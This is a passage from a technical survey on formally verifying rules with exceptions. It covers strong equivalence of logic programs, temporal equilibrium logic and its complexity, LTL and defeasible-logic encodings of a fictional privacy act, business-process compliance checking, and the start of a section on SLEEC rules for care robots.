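Under both programs, the robot must log its visit, whatever facts we add. If somebody adds the rule "carer ← log" to treat a log entry as evidence of a carer, Q has one stable model, {log, carer}, but P has none. If we assume a carer, "log" and "carer" can be derived only from each other. If we assume no carer, we can derive "log" and therefore "carer", which contradicts the assumption. Because P has no stable model, a sceptical reasoner would accept every conclusion from it.

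Infinitely many rules could be added to a program, but we can test strong equivalence without trying them all, by comparing pairs of sets (X, Y) with X ⊆ Y. A pair is a strong-equivalence model of a program if Y satisfies the rules, reading "not" as ordinary negation, and X satisfies the rules after simplifying them using Y, as in steps 1 and 2 of the test for stability. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly if they have the same strong-equivalence models. In the example, let X be empty and Y be {log, carer}. Simplifying P leaves "log ← carer", which the empty set satisfies, but simplifying Q leaves the fact "log", which the empty set does not satisfy. This pair is a certificate that P and Q are not strongly equivalent.

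The pairs also explain why we can replace part of a specification without rechecking the rest. Each rule excludes certain pairs, and the pairs of a combined program are those that none of its rules excludes. Adding a rule can only remove pairs, so logic programs are monotonic at this level. They become non-monotonic only when we select the stable models. Y is stable if (Y, Y) is one of the pairs and no pair (X, Y) has X a proper subset of Y. If we replace one part of a specification with a strongly equivalent part, the whole specification keeps the same pairs and therefore the same stable models, so everything we have proved about those models still holds.

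This makes strong equivalence easier to test than the weaker conditions. Testing it is coNP-complete, even for disjunctive programs, because a single pair that is quick to check can refute it. Uniform equivalence is Π2p-complete in general. It depends only on the pairs in which X equals Y or is as large as possible below Y, and for disjunctive programs it can be hard to confirm that no larger X qualifies. Ordinary equivalence is also Π2p-complete, since it includes deciding whether a program has no stable model. For head-cycle-free programs, all three tests are coNP-complete.

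We can use strong equivalence to remove an "or" before translation. The rule "anna ∨ bram" is not strongly equivalent to the two rules "anna ← not bram" and "bram ← not anna", because the two versions give different results when "anna ← bram" and "bram ← anna" are added. But if the specification also forbids Anna and Bram from both carrying the key, the two versions become strongly equivalent. An engineer can then use the version without "or", which has a short translation to SAT.

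The compiler must still handle loops correctly. The rule "p ← p" is strongly equivalent to having no rule for p, since it never derives anything. But the completion of "p ← p" is p ↔ p, which allows p to be true, while the completion without the rule is p ↔ ⊥. Removing the rule could therefore change the verdict of a verifier that uses completion without loop formulas or numbers.

Two strongly equivalent versions of a specification give the same results whatever rules are added to both, but the new rules can change those results. If the inquiry clears the nurse, the conclusion that she is suspended no longer follows from either version.

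In practice, people will not add arbitrary rules, but weakening the condition to cover only additions of a certain form gains little. Woltran (2007) reports in *A Common View on Strong, Uniform, and Other Notions of Equivalence* that any reasonable restriction on the form of the added rules leads back to ordinary, uniform or strong equivalence. Even if people may add only rules with a single atom as their condition, such as "carer ← log", the requirement is as strict as for arbitrary rules.

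Restricting the vocabulary of the additions is more useful. If the manager may add rules about staff and complaints but not about the internal atoms of the lock, the two versions only need to agree after additions of that kind. More replacements are then acceptable, but testing them is harder in general, being Π2p-complete like uniform equivalence.

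## Temporal equilibrium logic: defaults over unbounded time

A logic program has no built-in notion of time. Programmers usually add one by giving each atom a step number, so that "suspended" becomes "suspended at step 0", "suspended at step 1" and so on. Most solvers then have to know the last step in advance, but a care-home robot, for example, has no planned last step. Bozzelli and Pearce (2015) note in *On the complexity of Temporal Equilibrium Logic* that this requirement makes problems about unbounded time hard to solve.

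Temporal equilibrium logic, which Cabalar and Vega proposed in 2007, removes this limit. It uses the same formulas as LTL, but negation works like "not" in a logic program, so ¬alarm holds when nothing supports "alarm". Any implication with a negated condition can therefore serve as a default. Unlike ER-LTL, the logic needs no labels and allows rules to depend on each other circularly.

### Pairs of traces

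The definition extends the pairs of sets we used to test strong equivalence. An interpretation is a pair (H, T) of infinite traces with H(i) ⊆ T(i) at every step i. T contains the atoms we assume, and H contains those we have proved. The monotonic logic of these pairs is called temporal here-and-there, with H as "here" and T as "there".

An atom is true at step i if it belongs to H(i), and the operators ∧, ∨, X, F, G and U work as in LTL. Only implication differs, because φ → ψ has to hold for both (H, T) and (T, T). Since ¬φ is short for φ → ⊥, it holds exactly when φ is false in T, so failing to prove φ is not enough.

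A trace T is an equilibrium model of φ if

1. T satisfies φ as an ordinary LTL formula, and
2. (H, T) does not satisfy φ for any H that is smaller than T, meaning that H lacks at least one atom of T at some step and adds none.

The formula G(¬p → Xp) means "whenever p is not known, p holds next". In LTL, a trace satisfies it if p is never false twice in a row, so the trace in which p is always true satisfies it too. To find the equilibrium models, we fix a trace T that satisfies the formula and work out what H must contain. If p is false at step i of T, then ¬p holds there and H must contain p at step i + 1. If p is true at step i of T, the formula requires nothing of H at step i + 1. The smallest H therefore contains p at exactly the steps that immediately follow a step where p is false in T.

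T is an equilibrium model only if it equals this smallest H. So p must be false at step 0, because no step comes before it. At each later step, p must be true exactly when it was false one step earlier. The only trace that fits is false, true, false, true, and so on.

Temporal equilibrium logic also handles the frame default. In *Linear-Time Temporal Answer Set Programming*, Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues (2020) write it for a gun as G((•loaded ∧ ¬unloaded) → loaded), where • means "at the previous step". If the gun is loaded at step 0, the only infinite equilibrium model has it loaded forever, so "G loaded" follows. If we add that "unloaded" is true at step 2, the gun is loaded only at steps 0 and 1, so "G loaded" no longer follows.

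### Specifications without an equilibrium model

Suppose a robot must check on a resident infinitely often, which we write as GF check. This requirement is easy to satisfy in ordinary LTL, but it has no equilibrium model. If T contains infinitely many checks, we can remove any one of them to get a smaller H. H still contains infinitely many checks, so (H, T) satisfies the formula and T is not in equilibrium.

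If an engineer includes this formula in a system description and asks whether every equilibrium model satisfies "the robot never enters at night", the answer is a vacuous "yes", as it was for default theories with no extension and for the program "p ← not p".

In the earlier cases an exception defeated its own default, so an engineer could look for circular dependencies that pass through a "not". GF check contains no negation or implication, so it has no such dependency. Bozzelli and Pearce point out that an ordinary logic program without "not" has a stable model whenever it has a classical one, but that this is not guaranteed when time is infinite.

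An endless chain of support has the same effect. Consider the rules "p holds now if it holds next" and "p holds now if it is not known to hold next", written G(Xp → p) ∧ G(¬Xp → p). In LTL they are equivalent to G p, so the only candidate T contains p at every step. With this T, the second rule never applies, and the first derives each p only from the next one. The empty H satisfies both rules, so again there is no equilibrium model.

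The failure is less dangerous if the equilibrium models are the *permitted* traces and the verifier checks that every trace of a system is among them. With no permitted traces, every system fails the check, so the engineer will notice.

Aguado and colleagues describe a repair that adds the axiom G(check ∨ ¬check). This forces H and T to agree on "check", so H can no longer omit one. The equilibrium models of the combined formula are then exactly the traces with infinitely many checks. Adding such an axiom for every atom reduces the logic to LTL. It makes sense to add it for the robot's own actions, which no rule has to derive, and to leave it out for exceptions, which should be false unless something supports them. A verifier can't determine whether the specification's author has chosen the right atoms for this axiom.

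### The cost of finding an equilibrium model

A verifier should first confirm that the specification has an equilibrium model, to rule out vacuous success. Bozzelli and Pearce proved that deciding whether such a model exists is EXPSPACE-complete, with a lower bound that matches the upper bound Cabalar and Demri published in 2011. The problem is therefore provably harder than LTL satisfiability.

The table compares the two problems for several kinds of formula. Negation counts as an implication, because ¬φ means φ → ⊥. NEXPTIME is defined like NP, but with exponential instead of polynomial time, and it lies between PSPACE and EXPSPACE.

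| Formulas allowed | Is there an equilibrium model? | Is there an LTL model? |
|---|---|---|
| All | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| "Always" as the only temporal operator | EXPSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| No temporal operator inside another | NEXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Only X and U, no implication inside another | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Only X and F | Σ2p-complete | PSPACE-complete |
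| Only X and G, neither inside the other or itself | Σ2p-complete | NP-complete |
| No temporal operator inside another, no implication inside another | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The row for X and F is the only one in which equilibrium models are easier to find than LTL models. Without G, a formula cannot require anything to be true forever, so minimisation removes almost everything. If such a formula has an equilibrium model, it has one that is empty after a number of steps at most cubic in its length. In LTL, ¬F¬p is equivalent to Gp, but in temporal here-and-there it constrains only T and does not prove p.

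These fragments are of limited use for safety rules, which typically say that something must always hold unless an exception applies. The problem remains EXPSPACE-complete even for specifications written as temporal logic programs, because any formula can be converted into such a program in polynomial time. The rules of these programs apply at the first step, at every later step or as long-run requirements.

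### Why minimisation is so expensive

Part of the difficulty comes from minimizing infinite traces rather than from negation. Bozzelli and Pearce also considered *minimal* LTL models, which are traces that satisfy a formula but no longer do so no matter which atoms we remove. On finite traces, every satisfiable formula has one, because we can remove atoms only finitely many times. On infinite traces, the removal may never end, as with GF check, and deciding whether a minimal model exists is EXPSPACE-complete.

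The extra exponential in their algorithm comes from complementing an automaton. The algorithm first builds an automaton that accepts the formula's models, and this automaton may be exponentially larger than the formula. A second automaton accepts the models that are not minimal, by guessing a smaller model while it reads the trace. The minimal models are those that the first automaton accepts and the second rejects, so the algorithm has to complement the second automaton, which can make it exponentially larger again. The resulting search takes exponential memory.

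This extra power is enough to express the requirement that the robot report at every second step, which LTL cannot. With an additional atom "mark", we can write it as the conjunction of three formulas:

- G(report ∨ ¬report)
- G ¬¬mark
- G mark ∨ (mark ∧ G(mark ∨ X mark) ∧ (F(mark ∧ X mark) → G mark) ∧ F(mark ∧ ¬report))

The second formula requires a mark at every step of T without proving any of them. The first prevents H from omitting reports, so a smaller H can only omit marks. By the third formula, a smaller H must have marks at exactly the even steps, and at least one of these steps must lack a report. Such an H exists exactly if the robot misses a report at an even step, so the equilibrium models are the traces with a report at every even step and a mark at every step. Minimisation considers every possible marking and rules out the trace if any of them exposes a fault.

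Bozzelli and Pearce's hardness proof uses markings in the same way. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a given set of square tiles with coloured edges can fill a grid with 2ⁿ columns and any number of rows, so that adjacent edges match and the first and last tiles are the ones specified. This tiling problem is a standard EXPSPACE-complete problem. T lists the cells row by row, each as an n-bit column number followed by a tile. Adjacent cells in a row are easy to compare, but in the trace a cell comes about 2ⁿ cells after the one above it.

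The formula compares cells using nine tags. T contains all the tags at every step, while a smaller H keeps only one tag per step and so divides the trace into labelled segments. H satisfies the formula only if its tags mark a mistake, such as two cells in adjacent rows with the same column number and different colours on their shared edge. T is therefore an equilibrium model exactly when the tiling contains no mistakes, since any mistake would allow some smaller H to satisfy the formula. The formula has polynomial length because it describes only one pair of cells, and minimisation checks all the others.

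### Quantifying over propositions

The definition of an equilibrium model can also be written as a formula. Aguado and colleagues introduce a copy p′ of each atom p, so that p describes T and p′ describes H. They translate φ into φ\*, which replaces each atom with its copy and each implication ψ → χ with (ψ → χ) ∧ (ψ\* → χ\*). The equilibrium models of φ are then the traces that satisfy

φ ∧ ¬∃p′ (p′ < p ∧ φ\*)

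where p stands for all the atoms and p′ < p means that H is smaller than T. For GF check, this gives

GF check ∧ ¬∃check′ (G(check′ → check) ∧ F(check ∧ ¬check′) ∧ GF check′)

which no trace satisfies.

The translation is at most quadratic in length, but it produces a formula of quantified LTL, where ∃p′ ranges over every way of choosing the steps at which p′ is true. Satisfiability in this logic becomes one exponential harder with each alternation between "exists" and "for all". Here we ask whether a T exists such that all smaller H fail, which is one alternation and therefore adds one exponential.

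In general, we cannot remove the quantifier without adding atoms. Bozzelli and Pearce left open whether LTL could always express the set of equilibrium models. Cabalar, Diéguez and colleagues (2023) report in *Past-present temporal programs over finite traces* that it cannot always do so. The robot that reports at every second step is an example of a case where LTL cannot express the set.

### Checking a given system

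So far the question has been whether a specification has any equilibrium model. An engineer with a finished controller has a different question, whether all of the controller's traces are equilibrium models of the specification. This is easier. A counterexample is a trace T that either violates φ or comes with a smaller H for which (H, T) satisfies φ. Since one such H is enough, we can make it part of the counterexample. We let the copied atoms take any values at each step and ask an ordinary model checker to verify

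φ ∧ (p′ < p → ¬φ\*)

on all traces of this extended system. The quantifier has disappeared, and the problem is in PSPACE, as for LTL. (It is also PSPACE-hard, because the axioms of the form G(p ∨ ¬p) turn it into LTL model checking.) A positive answer also settles the question of consistency, because any trace of the controller is then an equilibrium model.

This argument applies only if the system determines every atom in the specification. If the rules contain atoms that the controller's traces do not record, such as "suspended", the verifier must also find suitable values for them.

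The same EXPSPACE-complete problem also arises if φ describes the system itself and we want to prove a property ψ of all its equilibrium models. The property holds in all of them exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ has no equilibrium model, because ¬ψ depends only on T and does not affect which atoms H may omit. The proof again succeeds vacuously if φ has no equilibrium model.

Checking whether one part of a specification can replace another takes less computation. As with logic programs, two formulas are strongly equivalent exactly if the same pairs (H, T) satisfy them at every step, and the translation φ\* reduces checking this to LTL satisfiability. The tool abstem performs this check for infinite traces using an existing LTL model checker, and it can also construct an automaton for the equilibrium models.

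### Finite traces and current tools

Most work on tools now concerns finite traces, which suit planning and the way solvers for logic programs work, but they change what formulas mean. On a finite trace, GF check only requires a check at the last step, and for each length there is exactly one equilibrium model, in which the robot checks only at the last step. The specification is no longer empty, but it now accepts a robot that neglects the resident until just before it shuts down. The alternating formula G(¬p → Xp) now has equilibrium models only of even length, because a trace that ended without p would need another step.

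The quantifier over H remains even when traces are finite. The marking method from the previous example still works with a small adjustment at the last step, so there is no obvious reason to expect the general problem to become as easy as LTL.

One useful class of rules, which Cabalar and colleagues call past-present programs, does compile into LTL on finite traces. Conditions in these rules may refer to the past and present, but conclusions only to the present. The translation uses Clark's completion and loop formulas, as for ordinary logic programs. In one of their examples, somebody loads a gun at the start, a shot from a loaded gun kills the target, a dead target causes a shot, and the target must be dead at the end. The completion accepts a trace in which the shot and the death occur together at the second step and justify each other. The loop formula excludes this trace, and the program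 has no equilibrium model. Because no rule refers to the future, such loops can only occur within a single step, so finitely many loop formulas are enough for traces of every length. The rule about alarms and carers fits this form.

The main solver is telingo, which extends the logic-program solver clingo with temporal operators. *Temporal Answer Set Programming on Finite Traces* (2018) presents both telingo and the finite-trace version of the logic. Telingo searches for equilibrium models incrementally, one trace length after another. This works well when the user wants a plan, but trying longer traces can never prove that no trace of any length satisfies the rules. An automaton can be used to prove this, and Aguado and colleagues show how to construct one for finite traces too.

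Recent work has extended the language further than the verification methods. *Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025) describes metric operators, which restrict "eventually" or "always" to an interval of time, such as the next ten minutes. It notes that one translation into ordinary logic programs depends on a fixed trace length and produces programs that are hard to interpret. *Implementing Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2026) translates metric programs for a fixed trace length and proves that the equilibrium models of the translated program correspond to those of the original. A verifier can rely on this translation up to the chosen length, but checking that a robot complies for 1,000 steps does not rule out a violation at step 1,001.

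Cabalar, Diéguez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Applications of Intuitionistic Temporal Logic to Temporal Answer Set Programming* that, for infinite traces, replacing temporal here-and-there with any of a range of weaker logics leaves the equilibrium models unchanged. This gives researchers more freedom in how they define and transform temporal programs, but it does not make equilibrium models easier to find.

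## A privacy act and the checking of business processes

Laws are full of defaults, and they raise two problems that did not come up in room 12. Permission for one act can depend on permission for another, and an offender can sometimes make up for a violation afterwards. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, combined the two in a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, to argue that LTL may not suit legal norms. The act has three sections:

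1. Collecting personal data is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal data before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical data is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal data.

The act defines personal and medical data so that they do not overlap. Suppose a company has no court order, collects both kinds of data and then destroys the personal data unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal data. But an excuse is not a permission, so the exception in section 3 does not apply, and collecting the medical data was illegal. Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and they all agreed. (He points out that only a court could really confirm it.)

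His verdicts for the possible situations are as follows.

| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Court order | Compliant |
| No court order, neither kind of data collected | Compliant |
| No court order, personal data collected and destroyed unread | Weakly compliant |
| No court order, personal data collected and not destroyed | Not compliant |
| No court order, medical data collected | Not compliant |

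"Weakly compliant" means that there was a violation but the company compensated for it, which is legal but less than ideal. The company in the example matches both the third and fifth rows, and the worse of the two verdicts applies.

### Permission written as a prediction

Governatori translates the act into LTL using a common definition from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Under this definition, an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. He writes a standing obligation with G, so the ban on collecting personal data is G ¬personal. Permission to collect it is then ¬G ¬personal, which in LTL is equivalent to F personal.

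For section 2 he adds an operator, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later. This is shorthand for an ordinary LTL formula, Gφ ∨ F(¬φ ∧ Fψ). With words in place of his letters, the act becomes:

- N1: ¬court → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- N2: court → F personal
- N3: G ¬personal → G ¬medical
- N4: F personal → F medical

He then considers a trace with no court order. The company collects both kinds of data at step 1 and destroys the personal data at step 2. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection, and N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because the company does collect personal data, which makes its condition false. N4 is true because the company collects both kinds. All four formulas also hold at every later step, so the trace passes even though collecting the medical data was illegal.

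The formulas also reject runs that they should accept. If the company had not collected the medical data, its run would have been weakly compliant, but N4 would still have rejected it because the company collected personal data without also collecting medical data. The company can therefore turn a rejected run into an accepted one by breaking the law a second time. Similarly, N2 rejects a run in which the company obtains a court order and never uses it.

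Governatori concludes that LTL might not be suitable for modelling norms and legal reasoning. He suspects that the problem extends to any logic in which an act is permitted if it occurs in at least one legal state. A compensated violation leads to a state that is still legal, if not ideal, so the violation itself would count as permitted in such a logic.

### Three formulas that classify every run

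Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the problem is in N1 to N4, not in LTL. N2 treats "permitted" as "will eventually happen", so it requires a company that may collect data to do so, when the company should also comply if it collects none. N3 should ban collecting medical data as long as collecting personal data is prohibited. Instead, it applies the ban only if personal data is never collected, so a company can escape the ban on medical data by violating the one on personal data.

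I find this diagnosis convincing because the rest of the translation is sound. Governatori handles exceptions much as ER-LTL does, by adding the negation of the exception's condition to the default. This correctly turns section 3 into "if collecting personal data is not permitted, do not collect medical data". His only error is writing "not permitted" as ¬F personal, which is equivalent to G ¬personal.

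Alechina and colleagues classify runs directly, with one formula for each verdict (the first is slightly shortened here):

- Fully compliant: G(court ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬court ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬court ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬court → ¬medical)
- Violating: F(¬court ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

They state that every run satisfies exactly one of the three. We can verify this by cases:

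1. The company collects medical data at some moment without a court order. The third formula is true and the other two are false. Governatori's trace belongs here.
2. It never does so, and never collects personal data without a court order either. Only the first formula is true.
3. It never collects medical data without an order, but at least once collects personal data without one. The first formula is false. If a destruction follows every such collection, the second is true and the third is false. If even one such collection has no destruction at that moment or later, the third is true and the second is false.

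These cases cover all runs and do not overlap. A model checker needs only the negation of the third formula, G(¬court → (¬medical ∧ (personal → F destroy))), which is true on exactly the runs that are fully or weakly compliant.

The formulas still do not quite match the act. "Destroy" does not identify the data, so destroying data once excuses every earlier unlawful collection. The formulas also set no time limit, so no one can prove from a finite log that a company will never destroy its illegal data. Alechina and colleagues kept Governatori's basic statements to make comparison easier, but they suggest replacing "destroy" with "not read until destroyed" and adding a deadline.

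### A second ground for permission

Governatori had anticipated such a reply. He conceded that his example shows only that one formalisation fails, and that somebody could work out which paths are legal and construct formulas from them. He considered this useless because people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and because the verification would always succeed, since the specification would come from the system under test.

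The second reason does not apply to the three formulas, because they come from the act rather than from a company's procedures, so a company can fail them. The first reason does apply, because Section 3 refers to a permission and the formulas contain none. Before writing them, somebody had to work out that collecting medical data is allowed exactly when there is a court order. The reply therefore shows that a person can compile these norms into LTL by hand after deriving the permissions.

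How much this matters becomes clear when the law changes. Suppose parliament adds a fourth section: collecting personal data is also permitted if the person consents. The new section does not mention medical data, and the wording of section 3 stays the same. But all three formulas change:

- Fully compliant: G(court ∨ consent ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬court ∧ ¬consent ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬court ∧ ¬consent ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G((¬court ∧ ¬consent) → ¬medical)
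- Violating: F(¬court ∧ ¬consent ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

The last part of the second formula, which concerns only medical data, is easy to overlook. Consider a company that collects personal data illegally, destroys it unread, and later collects medical data with consent. If an engineer leaves that part as G(¬court → ¬medical), this run satisfies none of the three formulas, so the classification is no longer complete.

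A better translation names the permission. We can write G(permitted ↔ court) and replace "court" with "permitted" in the original three formulas. When parliament adds consent, only the definition changes, to G(permitted ↔ (court ∨ consent)). This is Clark's completion for a single atom. Because the permission does not depend on itself, a program can generate the completion from the rules, so Governatori's first objection applies only to translating by hand.

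Old proofs still hold after this change, as they did when the robot received permission to answer alarms. If parliament then adds that a child's consent does not count, we have to recheck any company whose proof relied on consent.

According to ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, a speaker's page from 2017 or later, Governatori still argued that temporal logic either fails to capture some aspects of normative reasoning or produces outcomes that conflict with the expected legal ones. The three formulas are a counterexample to the second alternative, at least for his own act. The first is harder to dismiss, since a reader cannot recover the structure of the act from the formulas. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) takes a position in between. It holds that manual translation into LTL is possible but prone to human error, and that LTL is ideal for straightforward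 safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms.

Evidence from real laws is limited. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) reports that researchers have formalised only small portions of privacy laws, often with ad hoc interpretations made for one application. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (López and Hildebrandt, 2024) reviews 46 studies from 2017 or earlier. Model checking was the standard technique, but most of the studies did not consider changes in the law, where a manual translation is most likely to go wrong.

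### Checking a whole process

A company wants to know whether its procedures could ever break the law, not just whether they already have. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, describe procedures as process models. Tasks can be arranged in sequence, as alternatives of which exactly one happens, or in parallel, where they can happen in any order. Each task makes certain basic statements true or false, and these keep their values until another task changes them. The models are structured, meaning the blocks of tasks are properly nested, and acyclic, meaning no task happens twice in a run.

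Suppose a company signs up a customer by collecting her data and, in parallel, either asking for her consent or skipping that step. It then sends the data to a partner. The model of this process has four runs, because there are two alternatives and two possible orders.

An obligation in this framework has a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. There are two types:

- An achievement obligation is satisfied if the requirement holds at least once between the trigger and the deadline.
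- A maintenance obligation is satisfied if the requirement holds at every moment from the trigger to the deadline.

Suppose the trigger is collecting data, the requirement is consent, and the deadline is sending the data. The two runs in which the company asks for consent satisfy this achievement obligation, and the other two violate it. The process is therefore partially compliant, because at least one run satisfies the obligation, but not fully compliant, because not all of them do. The end of the process counts as a deadline for every obligation, so a company cannot postpone compliance forever, the way it can with "F destroy".

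Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2022) complete the complexity classification for full compliance in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*. An obligation is unconditional if it is in force throughout the run. "Literals" means that each part of an obligation is a basic statement or its negation, and "formulas" means that each part can be any propositional formula.

| Obligations | Full compliance | Partial compliance |
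|---|---|---|
| One, unconditional, literals | P | P |
| Several, unconditional, literals | P | NP-complete |
| One, conditional, literals | P | Not known in 2022 |
| Several, conditional, literals | P | NP-complete |
| Any of the above, but with formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

Full compliance is in coNP because a single violating run is a short certificate that a process is not fully compliant. The run contains each task at most once, so a checker can replay it quickly.

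One unconditional obligation is enough for coNP-hardness. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a propositional formula φ is true under all combinations of truth values. We construct a process that first makes every variable true and then goes through the variables one by one, each time choosing between a task that makes the variable true and one that makes it false. The only obligation is to maintain φ. Every combination of values occurs at the end of some run, so the process is fully compliant exactly if φ is always true. With 20 variables, the process has more than a million runs but only about 40 tasks.

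The difficulty in this construction comes from the number of runs and from the way tasks far apart in the process can jointly determine whether φ is true. The construction contains no defaults or exceptions.

With literals, an algorithm can avoid listing the runs. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues search for a violation instead of proving compliance directly. Each obligation can fail in only two or three patterns, such as when the trigger occurs and the deadline then arrives without the requirement ever holding in between. The algorithm selects a task that could be the trigger and works outwards from the innermost blocks. For each block, it records whether some run of the block helps to complete the pattern, has no effect on it or prevents it. There are only a few of these labels, so combining blocks is fast, and the total time is polynomial in the size of the process and the number of obligations.

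The algorithm can check full compliance one obligation at a time, because a run that violates any obligation disproves full compliance. Partial compliance requires one run that satisfies all the obligations together, which separate checks cannot establish. Deciding partial compliance is NP-complete for several obligations, even if they contain only literals.

### How exceptions turn literals into formulas

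Sections 1 and 3 of the privacy act fit the polynomial case as long as a court order is the only ground for permission. For section 1, we take the collection of personal data as both the trigger and the deadline, and the court order as the requirement, so the order must be in force at the moment of collection. Section 3 works the same way for medical data, once somebody has derived the permission.

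Section 2 already causes trouble because its trigger combines two literals, collection and the absence of a court order. When parliament adds consent as an exception, the requirement in the other two sections becomes "court or consent", which is also a compound formula. In general, each additional exception to a ban adds an alternative to the requirement.

With many exceptions, the problem becomes coNP-hard again. Suppose a company may keep personal data as long as at least one of several grounds is still valid. Each fork in its process has two branches, which withdraw different grounds. To find a violation, we have to choose a branch at every fork so that together they withdraw all the grounds. This is propositional satisfiability in another form: the forks are the variables, the grounds are the clauses, and each branch withdraws the clauses that it makes true. (If no task could withdraw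 a ground, each task that established one could simply set "permitted" to true, and a single literal would be enough.)

So exceptions can take a specification out of the polynomial case, but they do not make it harder to check than a single obligation without exceptions that is stated as a formula.

### Defeasible logic

All of this assumes that we already know which obligations are in force. Defeasible logic, the formalism for which Maher proved the linear bound, is one way to work that out from rules with exceptions. It has facts, strict rules (→) that hold without exception, defeasible rules (⇒), and defeaters (⇝) that only block conclusions. A priority relation specifies which of two rules with opposite conclusions is stronger.

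A conclusion q follows by default if it follows from the facts and strict rules alone, or if all of these conditions hold:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q applies.
2. We can prove that ¬q does not follow from the facts and strict rules.
3. Every rule for ¬q either has a condition that provably fails, or is weaker than some rule for q that applies.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, add obligations (O) and permissions (P), and show that the time remains linear. They use the extended logic to encode an Australian law that forbids credit activities without a licence and sets a penalty of 2,000 units for violations. We can write the privacy act in the same way:

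- r1: ⇒O ¬personal ⊗ destroy
- r2: court ⇒P personal
- r3: ⇒O ¬medical
- r4: P personal ⇒P medical

Here r2 is stronger than r1, and r4 is stronger than r3. In this logic, A ⊗ B means that B becomes obligatory once somebody has violated A.

For the company in the original example, r2 does not apply, so collecting personal data is forbidden. The company violated this ban and compensated for it. r4 applies only if collecting personal data is *permitted*, and the company's collecting some does not make it permitted. The ban on medical data therefore remains in force and the company violated it, which is the verdict the lawyers gave. To allow for consent, we add the rule "consent ⇒P personal", make it stronger than r1 and leave everything else unchanged.

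The operator ⊗ also affects what counts as compliance. Suppose a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. A customer who pays late with 10% interest has violated two rules if we write these as three separate rules, but if we write them as one chain, she has complied with the contract, though not in the ideal way. Deadlines need an explicit treatment of time, which *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) adds to a related logic of violations.

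A missing priority between rules can hide a violation. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule has priority, neither obligation follows, and both entering and staying out are "weakly permitted", meaning only that they are not provably forbidden. A verifier that looks for violated obligations would therefore approve an ambulance that stays outside. ER-LTL would impose both obligations, so no ambulance could comply and the conflict would be obvious.

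### Cheap rules and many runs

Maher's algorithm first translates priorities and defeaters into ordinary defeasible rules, which lengthens the rule set by at most a constant factor. When it then derives a literal, it removes that literal from the conditions of all rules. When it proves that a literal does not follow, it removes every rule that has the literal as a condition. A rule supports its conclusion once all its conditions have been removed, and a literal has no support if no rules for it remain. The algorithm deletes each occurrence of a literal at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of symbols in the rules.

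Reasoning in defeasible logic is so much faster than in default logic because the algorithm doesn't have to guess. Given the rules "⇒ a" and "⇒ ¬a", default logic has two extensions to consider, while defeasible logic derives neither a nor ¬a. To decide whether a follows, the algorithm only has to look at the rules for a and ¬a. The derivation is also a short certificate, both for conclusions that follow and for those that provably do not.

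But some conclusions belong to neither group. Suppose again that Ana's access to the medicine cupboard and Ben's depend only on each other. The cupboard stays shut by default, and Ana's access is a reason to open it. To derive that it must stay shut, we first have to prove that Ana's access does not follow. That proof needs one about Ben's access, which in turn needs the one about Ana's, so neither can start. The logic therefore neither derives the ban nor proves that it does not follow. A verifier that ignored every ban it could not derive would let the cupboard be opened. To be sound, a verifier must require a proof that the ban does not follow. If no rules depend on each other in a circle, such a proof exists for every ban that does not follow. Maher expects a version of the logic that detects these circles to take quadratic time.

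To verify a process against defeasible rules without such circles, we again look for a violating run. A checker can compute the obligations after each task of a candidate run in linear time and compare them with what the company did. A violating run is therefore still a short certificate, and checking full compliance on acyclic processes stays in coNP. The example with many grounds for keeping data shows that the problem is also coNP-hard, since each ground can be a permissive rule that overrides the same ban. This is the same class as for one obligation without exceptions, so the defaults don't raise the worst-case complexity.

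The result depends on how quickly we can work out what the rules require in a single situation. If the rules were written in Reiter's default logic, where this can already be Π2p-complete, a violating run might no longer be a certificate that we could check quickly.

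## Care robots: checking rules that contain "unless"

Defeasible logic is quick to compute with, but few lawyers or carers could write their rules in it. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) present a language for robot rules that they developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. They call the rules SLEEC rules, after the five concerns in the title. A rule has the form "when event then response unless condition", and an "unless" clause can require a different response.

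An event, such as a fall, happens at a particular moment. Measures are values that the robot can query at any time, such as the user's level of distress. An event triggers the rule, and the conditions after "unless" refer to measures. The response is an event that must happen, usually before a deadline, or one that must not happen for a stated time.

### Which "unless" wins

One published rule is for a robot that helps a physically impaired person to dress. With shorter names, it reads:

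- when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds
- unless underdressed then Refuse within 30 seconds
- unless distress > medium then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds

The last "unless" clause whose condition is true determines the response, so we read the rule from the bottom up:

| Distress above medium? | Underdressed? | Clause that wins | The robot must |
|---|---|---|---|
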